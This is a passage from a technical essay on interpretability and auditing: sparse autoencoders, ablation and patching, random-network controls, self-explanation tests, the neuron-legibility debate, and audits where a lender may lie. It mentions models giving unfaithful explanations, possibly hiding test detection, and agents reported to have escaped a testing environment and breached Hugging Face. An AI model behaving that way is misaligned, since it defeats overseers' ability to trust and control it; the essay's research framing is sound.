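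Günther and colleagues say their results don't make explanations worthless for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional false lead may do little harm. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. For example, when LIME gave a large weight to the word "Posting" in a program that sorted messages about religion, a developer could delete the word from a message, rerun the program and see whether the classification changed. If it didn't, she would have lost a few minutes. But a regulator who saw only the refused applicant's explanation, which showed 0 for area, would get no such prompt to test the effect of area.

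## Explanations drawn from inside a network or from its own words

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals relate a model's inputs to its outputs. Someone with access to a network's weights can also record what each unit computes and look for the mechanism that turns inputs into outputs. If the model is a language model, people can ask it to explain its outputs, or have a second model describe the first one's internal activity in words.

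### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

To find out what a neuron does, a researcher can run many texts or images through the network and look for what the ones that activate the neuron most have in common. The answer is often confusing. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes an attempt to use GPT-4 to explain the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, about 1.7% of the total.

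The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It does this by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neuron activity. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts, with the activity of neuron 1 listed first:

- French text: (1, 0)
- computer code: (0, 1)
- legal text: (0.6, 0.8)

Neuron 1 responds to both French and legal text, which are unrelated. This can cause confusion, because a French text with a lot of code in it could produce (0.6, 0.8), the same output as a legal text. Sharing neurons in this way, called superposition, therefore works best when concepts rarely occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a tiny model had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. The model shared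 neurons between features when the features were rare, but not when many of them occurred at once.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. If the two-neuron layer represented only two concepts, along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), each neuron would respond to both, even though each concept could have its own neuron.

### Rewriting a layer as a sparse sum

If concepts are directions, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that they train for this purpose. It takes the activity x of one layer and rewrites it as a sum of features, most of which are zero for any given input:

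x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + constant

Each dᵢ is a direction that the autoencoder learns, and zᵢ is how strongly that feature is present, which can't be negative. The autoencoder calculates each zᵢ as a weighted sum of x, replaced by 0 if it is negative. Training adjusts the directions and weights to minimise, over many inputs,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

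Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions above, λ is 0.1, and the layer's activity is (1.2, 1.6). That activity equals 2 × legal text, which gives a loss of 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. It also equals 1.2 × French plus 1.6 × code, which gives a loss of 0 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28. The legal-text description has the lower loss, so training favours it, even though it is wrong if the text was French with a lot of code.

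The penalty also lowers the strengths slightly. A strength of 1.95 for legal text has an error of 0.05² = 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.195, for a total of 0.1975, so the autoencoder gets a lower total by slightly understating the feature. A common alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label. Researchers usually give a language model some passages that activate a feature, ask it to describe the feature, and test whether a language model can use the description to tell where the feature is active.

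The rewriting loses information that evidently affects the model's performance. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activity with the reconstruction from a leading autoencoder of the time usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

### Switching parts off and tracing circuits

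A feature may be active whenever the model discusses law and still have no effect on what it writes. To test for an effect, researchers can remove the feature from the layer's activity (ablation) or add more of it (steering) and see whether the output changes.

The small loan network shows how this works and can mislead. It has two units, u (income minus debt, or 0 if negative) and v (debt minus 2, or 0 if negative), and its score is 2u − v − 1. For the average applicant, u is 2 and v is 0, so the score is 3. Setting u to 0 lowers the score to −1, so the approval depends on u.

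For the applicant with income 1 and debt 3, u is 0, v is 1 and the score is −2. Ablating u does nothing because it is already 0. Ablating v raises the score to −1, which is still a refusal, so neither ablation changes the decision. But if the researcher copies in the average applicant's value of u, a technique called activation patching, the score becomes 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and the lender approves the loan. The applicant was refused because u was inactive, which ablation can't show.

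A circuit is a part of the network that is enough to produce some behaviour. One way to trace a circuit is:

1. Choose two inputs that lead to different outputs.
2. Patch or ablate the components nearest the output, and keep the ones that matter.
3. Do the same for the components that feed into those, and continue back to the input.
4. Ablate everything outside the circuit and check that the behaviour survives.

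One of the best-known circuits completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben had lunch, and Ben passed the salt to" with "Anna". *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes that 2022 result as very complex for such a simple behaviour. The circuit involved more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words, and the researchers did not try to explain the network's ordinary neurons. The post reports that newer circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (an attention head has 64 channels). The comparison is imperfect because the newer circuits come from models trained to have few connections.

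Redundancy causes a further problem. Suppose a network approves a loan if either of two units is active, and both are. Ablating either one alone doesn't change the decision, so each looks irrelevant. Two researchers who each keep a different unit will find different circuits that both produce the approval and pass step 4.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested so many points that some matched the photographs by chance. If a researcher tests 1,000 points that have no real connection with the photographs, about 50 will pass the usual 5% threshold.

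*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports similar results in networks with random weights. In the paper's own example, the researchers recorded the activity of an untrained version of BERT, a language model, on 300 sentences from film reviews. They found patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, on this activity, and it predicted the sentiment better than chance.

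A standard correction for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss because the probe did find information about sentiment. The words of the review could still be recovered after passing through random weights, and the probe learned to use them. But this doesn't show that the network itself computes sentiment.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders in this way. They compared trained Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with several randomised versions. They trained autoencoders on each version, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a language model write and test descriptions of the features. In one test, the language model was given passages with some words marked and judged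 whether the feature was active on those words.

In the larger models, descriptions of features from random networks often scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared. This suggests that the random networks did well because a word such as "bank" always entered them as the same numbers, so an autoencoder could find a feature that was active on "bank", and a language model could easily describe it.

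The features did differ in kind. In trained models, features from later layers were active on a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. Sparse autoencoders may therefore be finding something real in trained models, but the study shows that a good average score for the descriptions is poor evidence that they are.

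### The statistical remedy

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a comparison with some alternative account. The simplest alternative is that training made no difference. To test it, a researcher runs the whole analysis again on copies of the network with random weights:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of copies)

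Suppose a probe predicts sentiment with 80% accuracy in the trained network and 70% on average in 99 random copies, and three of the copies reach 80%. Then p is 4 ÷ 100, or 4%, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But training accounts for only 10 of the 30 percentage points above guessing. For probes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found that this kind of comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

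Researchers can also randomise only one part of the network to find out where a pattern arose, or compare the network with a partly trained version to find out when. Both comparisons are easy to run, whereas neuroscientists can't randomise a brain.

The paper calls beating a random network a low bar. In the loan approval with two active units, both circuits would beat a random network, so the test can't show which is the explanation. The paper calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions. In the loan example, the researcher would ablate both units together and learn that either is enough. Probes have a different weakness because many explanations fit the same data equally well, and the remedy is to allow only simpler explanations.

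### Asking a model for its reasons

A language model can explain its answers, but it produces those explanations the same way it produces any other text, so it may give a plausible reason that played no part in its answer. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model's answer changes when the hint is removed, the hint influenced the answer, and a faithful explanation should include it.

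Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, using online posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. A user added an opinion ("I'm pretty sure the poster is not the asshole"), and the model agreed with it. The researchers then asked the model whether it would have answered differently without the opinion. In half of the 300 cases, the correct answer was yes.

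Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered yes every time, while Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger one, always answered no. Each was right in half of the cases, but a user could not tell from the answers which half.

The small model improved greatly after the researchers trained it to predict the effects of changes to its prompts. It then answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not, although none of the training examples were of this type. The larger model still recognised only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

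The small model may have improved without learning to inspect itself. In a separate test, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen's behaviour. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. A model that could consult its own workings should have had an advantage. An earlier study of the same two models did find such an advantage in tests with hints, so the question is still open.

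Free-form explanations improved less. Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words, then had other models use the explanations to predict that behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

### Does an explanation help anyone predict the model?

Planted hints are artificial, so the main experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in August 2026 used behaviour that arose on its own. Their system ran a model 30 times on each prompt from real user conversations, and an AI investigator looked for surprising behaviour. The investigator then edited the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find out what caused the behaviour.

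In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, explained a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 runs. After the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The arithmetic was the same, so the names had apparently misled it.

The researchers turned each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims were plausible, because the investigator had thought each of them worth testing. After filtering, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

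Another AI model then read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of one of three tools, which all read Gemma's internal activity:

- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features, with a short description of each.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes the activity at a chosen word in free text.
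- An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about the activity.

Each score below is the probability that the predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With sparse autoencoder | With natural-language autoencoder | With activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
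| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.812 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.654 | 0.784 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The researchers also tried other settings and had an AI model revise the prompts overnight, but neither helped.

The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but they included the causal link between them for only three of 479 true claims. The descriptions could also mislead the predictor. In one case, a user asked a general question about streamers, and Gemma filled in the name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

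This is the same test researchers use to measure simulatability with people, except that the reader is an AI model. The test is limited because the predictors could only read Gemma's activity, since a predictor that could intervene would more or less be running the experiment. That rules out patching and steering, the best ways to establish causes inside a network. Nobody knows how high a perfect predictor would score. Similar tools have helped in audits of models with planted behaviours, such as those in AuditBench. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural one is already in the prompt.

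Supporters of these tools often say their real use is to suggest hypotheses, which people can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some odd behaviour. When they gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour, each model named the same cause within its first three guesses at least 60% of the time in every case. Four cases is a small sample, but the results make it doubtful that the tool was needed.

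For behaviour like this, editing the prompt works better than any of the tools and costs about $2 per investigation. The tools are most needed in hard cases where no edit gives a clear answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it had detected a test without writing that it had. In those cases, nobody can check the tools' results by editing the prompt.

### Are neurons legible after all?

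Sparse autoencoders are worth the trouble only if neurons are hard to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who helped popularise the idea of superposition, argues that most neurons are not hard to read, though he calls this a working hypothesis. He says he and his colleagues misread the early evidence, including a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to store a car feature in unrelated dog neurons. It was the only circuit of its kind that they published, and he knows of no other.

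He thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that grow outwards from one concept during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call these responses unrelated. He also retrained InceptionV1 with modern design improvements and found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

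A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each direction is a "pole". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity to include. These choices matter a great deal because a generous reader can find a common theme in almost any list. For example, only someone who knows the neuron's history would group "Do it yourself" with "iy".

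Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed with measurements on a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the parts of the network they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they examined. Using these descriptions, a judge model could tell passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activity with activity simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

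The 73% result for repairing damage is better evidence than the 95% result for distinguishing the passages that most activate a neuron from random text. Distinguishing them is fairly easy, and Heap and colleagues found that descriptions can do well on similar tests in random networks. To repair damage, a description must capture something that the trained model uses.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The neuron seems to have two unrelated functions when judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time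 or less.

Critics have objected to both the evidence and the conclusion. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons (the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family), but the number they needed for each word rose about twentyfold. The number matters more than the share to someone who wants to follow one prediction, because they have to read all of those neurons.

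According to an *MIT Technology Review* article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. A person can know the main function of nearly every neuron without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce an answer, so Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% conflict less directly than they seem to.

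Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes an intermediate position. She expects superposition in the residual stream, the shared list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. She reasons that saving space matters more in the residual stream, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, researchers could read neurons directly but would still need something like an autoencoder for the residual stream.

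### Useful tools or full understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from full reverse-engineering almost a year before Cammarata's essay. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and his colleagues recommend choosing a task that stands in for a real safety problem, trying the simplest methods first, and building something more complex only when those fail. On this view, whether a network is really made of neurons a person can understand matters less than whether reading them helps with the task. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

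A reader of Nanda and colleagues' post objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important discoveries, such as Newton's and Darwin's. That is true of some discoveries, but supporters of a hopeless research programme could make the same argument, so it doesn't help anyone choose between programmes. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* gives a better reply, that circuits have become much simpler in a few years and that researchers can check them by ablation.

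The two sides disagree more about where to spend effort than about the facts. Cammarata's hypothesis could affect that choice, because full understanding would be easier to attempt if people could read neurons directly. The pragmatists would still want to see a benefit, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) provides early evidence. Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer models worked about as well as trained methods did. These results are respectable for a method that needs no extra training, but they fall well short of showing that anyone understands the model.

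### When only another AI can check

In much of this work, one AI model writes the description and another scores it. Whether the result counts as human understanding depends partly on the definition used. Miller's definition refers to "an observer", which might be an AI model, while Molnar's requires a human.

What a person can do with the description matters more than who produced it. An AI investigator found out why Gemma misread the random-number function, but anyone can understand the one-sentence explanation, rename the two parameters and see the mistake almost disappear. That person then knows a cause of the mistake and can predict what happens in similar cases, even though she wouldn't have found the cause herself.

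At one minute each, a person would need 640 eight-hour days to read descriptions of all 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. She would have to take nearly all of the descriptions on trust. She could test a random sample of 50 by experiment, and if 48 held up, she would have good grounds for relying on the rest. She would then know something about how reliable the descriptions are without understanding the network itself, much as a patient can know that a laboratory is reliable without understanding blood chemistry.

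Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that an explanation in this field should be causal and falsifiable. An explanation can meet both conditions even if only a machine can test it, so a faithful account of a network may be one that no person understands. A hospital or a lender might reasonably rely on such an account if the checker is good, but that is a large assumption at present. In Heap and colleagues' study, automated scores were often as high for networks that had learned nothing as for trained ones, and in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment the descriptions did not even help another AI.

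## Algorithm audits and what explanations add to them

An algorithm audit is a structured test of whether a system has a stated property. In a simple audit, a regulator can submit two loan applications that differ only in area and compare the decisions, without needing to understand the lender's model.

### The parts of an audit

An audit has five parts:

| Part | In the loan audit |
|---|---|
| System | The model that the lender uses today |
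| Auditor | The regulator |
| Access | She can submit invented applications and see the decisions |
| Property | A change of area alone can change a decision |
| Verdict | Yes or no, with a stated chance of error |

An explanation gives the reasons for a model's output, while an audit checks whether the system has a particular property. Model B (score = 2 × income − debt − area − 3) is easy to understand, but it fails an audit for dependence on area because area is in the formula. A deep network that nobody can understand would pass the same audit if changing the area never changed a decision.

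The result of an audit also depends on which property it tests. Model A passes this audit, but it could fail one that required equal approval rates if incomes differ between areas. Asking an auditor to check whether a lender "discriminates" therefore doesn't specify which property to test.

An auditor cannot determine some properties of a model from its outputs, however many applications they submit. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calls a property testable if any two models that give the same output for every input must either both have it or both lack it. Dependence on area is testable, but whether the lender trained its model on loan officers' old refusals is not, because the formula could be the same either way.

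### The tools auditors have

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI and interviewed 35 people who do this work or build tools for it. They sorted the tools into seven stages:

| Stage | What the tools are for | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Finding systems that need an audit and the harm they may do | 43 |
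| Standards | Setting principles, checklists and documentation | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Getting controlled access to a company's models or data | 12 |
| Data collection | Gathering evidence without the company's help | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measuring accuracy or fairness, or explaining behaviour | 116 |
| Audit communication | Presenting the results | 2 |
| Advocacy | Getting somebody to act on the results | 13 |

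The counts are approximate. They add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages, and another tally in the same paper is slightly higher for most stages. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives the survey's total as 435, apparently from a later version. These differences are too small to change the main finding that most of the tools help people set standards or measure performance, while very few help them find harms or get anything changed afterwards. Of the 184 standards tools, 75 are just statements of principle.

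The survey found 33 explanation tools, and SHAP was the most popular performance-analysis tool on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. But some interviewees doubted explanation tools. One government auditor pointed out that a tool can alter inputs arbitrarily and produce combinations that no real user has. Explanation tools were more often proprietary than other tools (42% against 22%), which makes their methods harder to check.

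Many auditors had trouble getting any data. One said that companies usually let in only "the people who are willing to say nice things" about the technology. A journalist preferred to work from outside anyway, because a system affects people through its outputs. Outside auditors can also lose access. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data donated by users.

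Ojewale and colleagues recruited their interviewees mostly through their own professional networks, and mostly in North America, so auditors elsewhere may have different complaints. A follow-up, *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, adds that evaluation tools often work in only one language and don't account for the context in which people use a system.

One response is to standardise audits. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists the lack of standard metrics and certifications among the main barriers. But *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of software that weighs DNA evidence, notes that an auditor can follow a standard and still hold nobody to account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a body to audit the auditors, and suggests measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This comparison seems a sensible minimum, though auditors would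 also agree if they all used the same flawed tool.

### Testing random pairs

Yadav and colleagues asked whether explanations can make an audit shorter. In their set-up, an auditor tests whether a model is sensitive to one feature, such as area. She chooses an input, and the model's owner returns the decision and an explanation. She then either chooses another input or stops and gives her verdict. They call two inputs a responsive pair if the inputs differ only in that feature but receive different decisions.

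Without explanations, the auditor can try pairs at random until she finds a responsive one. If a share ε of all pairs is responsive, the chance that n random pairs all miss is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 1%, this probability falls below 5% at n = 299. She therefore needs about 300 pairs, or 600 applications, to have a 95% chance of finding a dependence that shows in 1% of pairs. One responsive pair proves that the model uses area, but finding none doesn't prove that it ignores area, because the dependence may be rarer than 1%. Yadav and colleagues allow for this by defining a successful auditor as one who never reports that a model uses a feature it ignores, but who may miss a dependence rarer than ε.

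The share can be as low as 1% even when the model always uses the feature. Under model B, moving someone from area 1 to area 3 lowers the score by 2. This changes the decision only for people who would score above 0 but no more than 2 in area 1. Moving the refused applicant lowers his score from −2 to −4, so the lender refuses him either way. An auditor could detect the use of area from this one pair only by seeing the scores, not just the decisions.

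### One honest counterfactual

If the auditor knows that the model is a weighted sum, one truthful counterfactual can replace all 300 pairs. In such a model, the smallest change that reaches the boundary between approval and refusal alters each feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature changes only if its weight isn't zero.

Here is the audit of model B, using the refused applicant. The weights are 2, −1 and −1, their squares add up to 6, and he needs 2 more points to reach the boundary. Each feature changes by its weight × 2 ÷ 6:

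- income: +0.67
- debt: −0.33
- area: −0.33

Area has changed, so the model uses it and the audit is over. Under model A, area would have stayed the same.

The auditor can now work out the lender's entire decision rule, which is more than she asked for. The changes in income, debt and area are in the ratio 2 : −1 : −1, which gives her the weights up to a common scale. The new point, with income 2.67, debt 1.67 and area 0.67, lies on the boundary, and 2 × 2.67 − 1.67 − 0.67 is 3. So the lender approves people for whom 2 × income − debt − area is above 3. A lender that wants to keep its model secret has good reason to worry about this. Yadav and colleagues suggest that future audits use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a claim without revealing the information behind it.

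The result depends on the lender using straight-line distance and letting every feature change. If the lender instead added up the absolute changes or held area fixed, an honest counterfactual could leave area unchanged, and an auditor who assumed the straight-line method would wrongly clear model B. She therefore has to agree on the method with the lender before she starts.

It also depends on knowing the type of model. If the model could be any continuous function, one counterfactual might say nothing about how the lender treats other people. For cases where the auditor can list a finite number of possible models, Yadav and colleagues give a general recipe:

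1. Start with every model that the lender might be using.
2. Ask about the input whose answer will eliminate the most models, even if the answer is the least helpful one.
3. Remove the models that disagree with the decision or the explanation.
4. Stop when all the remaining models agree on the property.

Suppose the candidates are model A, model B and a third model that penalises area twice as heavily as B. The auditor asks about someone with income 3, debt 1 and area 3. The lender refuses that person, which rules out A. Both remaining models use area, so the auditor can stop, even though she still doesn't know which one the lender has. Auditing can therefore be easier than learning the model.

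### Anchors and decision paths

In the worst case, an anchor adds nothing to an audit, even though it gives the auditor the decision for everyone its rule covers.

Suppose an auditor knows that the lender refuses everyone below some income but not what that income is. She asks about someone with income 2, and the lender refuses and gives the anchor "income is at most 2". This has no exceptions, but she could have worked it out from the refusal alone. She would have learned much more from "income is at most 2.9". An anchor can also add nothing to the decision when there are many features. If the model decides by the sign of a weighted sum with no constant, doubling every feature doubles the score but keeps its sign, so the decision stays the same. An anchor that covers only such scaled copies of the applicant is correct for every model of this type that makes the same decision about him, so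 it rules out none of them.

Ordinary anchors do better. Yadav and colleagues simulated an audit of weighted-sum models on three standard data sets, using a box of fixed size around each input as the anchor. The auditor could treat up to 30 points from each box as extra answers without asking more questions. On the income data set, she needed fewer than half as many questions to estimate the weights equally well. But the simulation centred each box on its input, and an uncooperative lender could choose less helpful boxes.

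For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. If area is on the path, the auditor stops. If not, she changes an answer on the path to explore another branch. At worst she has to explore the whole tree, but on average she needed far fewer questions than that, as these results for trees up to 15 questions deep show:

| Data set | Feature | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
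|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | Type of wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | Sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

The comparison makes the path method look slightly better than it is. A tree can split on sex and still give the same decision on both branches. The path method would then report that the model is sensitive to sex, while random testing would correctly find no responsive pair at that point.

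### When the lender may be lying

We have assumed so far that the lender tells the truth. A lender under investigation has an obvious motive to lie, and it can manipulate common explanation tools to produce the explanations it wants.

If the lender uses model B but answers every question from model A, the auditor can't detect this from the answers. Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the model to a trusted third party, who would answer in the lender's place. If the auditor also has real refusal letters to compare with the answers, the lender may have to report its decisions truthfully, but it could still lie about the reasons.

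Suppose a lender reports model B's decisions but gives the counterfactual from model A: raise income by 0.8, lower debt by 0.4 and leave area unchanged. An auditor can easily check that this change brings the applicant to the boundary, and it does, because the two models agree about everyone in area 1. But the lender falsely claims that this is the nearest such point, when it is 0.89 away in a straight line and the nearest is 0.82 away. Yadav and colleagues propose sampling points closer than the reported one to see whether the lender approves any of them. In this example, only about 0.55% of that space is on the approved side, so the auditor would need about 540 samples for a 95% chance of catching the lie.

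In this case, the auditor can expose the lie with far fewer queries. The false counterfactual still describes someone on the decision boundary, where decisions are most sensitive to any feature the model uses. The auditor can raise that person's income very slightly to get an approval, then change the area from 1 to 3. Model B refuses the second query, which shows that it uses area. This works because the auditor sees the model's real decisions and because area has the same effect on everybody, which may not be true in a neural network.

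Checking anchors can take more work than the anchors save. Under the usual statistical guarantee, an auditor needs about 18,400 cases to estimate an anchor's precision to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. Testing the 300 random pairs requires no explanations. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the auditor should ignore anchors and test pairs when the owner is likely to lie.

### Checking explanations from outside

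Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor with less power, who can't choose the inputs. She sees only a random sample of applicants, with the lender's decision and explanation for each, as a group of customers might if they pooled their letters. She wants to know whether the explanations match the model.

An explanation's error is the share of people in the region it covers for whom its simple model gives a different output from the real model. The auditor sets a maximum acceptable error, γ, and tries to estimate the share of applicants whose explanations have a larger error.

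An auditor can check an explanation only against other people who fall inside its region. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region. If λ is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 contains on average one person in that region, and she would need a sample of about a million to find 100. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that combining weak evidence from many regions doesn't, in general, solve this problem. For any auditing method, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the method has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate if the sample is smaller than roughly 1/λ, up to factors that depend on the accuracy she wants.

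They also found a method that succeeds with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

applicants, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ε₁ is the relative margin allowed around γ, and ε₂ is the margin allowed on the final share. With γ = 0.2, ε₁ = 0.25 and ε₂ = 0.05, this is about 40,000 applicants if every region contains at least 1% of the population, and about 400 million if the smallest contains one person in a million.

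Regions that small are normal when there are many features. To show why, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg placed the data on three spheres, one inside another, and gave the middle sphere a different label from the other two. The explanation is a ball around a point on the outer sphere, with a flat boundary inside it. The flat boundary fits the curved spheres well only if the ball is small, and a small ball contains almost nobody. With d features, either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the population. That limit is one person in nine for 3 features and about one in 1.2 billion for 20, and even a small photograph has thousands of features.

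The prospects are better for tables with few columns, where an anchor may cover a good share of applicants. The result does not apply to SHAP, which has no clear region to check. Passing this test would not be enough to make an explanation trustworthy, because it could match the model locally and still mislead people in some other way.

Customers who pool their letters can't verify a complex model's explanations without trusting the company, which is a problem where the law requires explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only way forward is an auditor with more access, possibly to the model's weights or training data. Even an auditor who could only choose the model's inputs would avoid some of the difficulty, because she could invent 100 applicants inside a tiny region instead of waiting for real ones to fall there. She would still have to make them realistic, which is hard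 for photographs.

### How much access is enough

Companies resist giving auditors access, partly to protect trade secrets and personal data, and the access they do give can be narrow. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

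Goyal and colleagues measured how much access to a model helps an auditor by training small networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see. The benefit of access was different for each of their three tasks.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor was reasonably large. Seeing the model's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The smaller benefit of internal access makes sense because an auditor can estimate the gap from outputs alone.

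In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however much data they had. Seeing the model's score helped, and seeing the internal numbers from its layers helped further, including those from the layer closest to the input, which probably retains details that later layers lose. This resembles the case of the lying lender, but the developer in the experiment passed on the substituted input's internal numbers unaltered, and a more careful liar might fabricate those too.

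The third task was to detect lies told by four language models. Here the score is the probability that the auditor rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer:

| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

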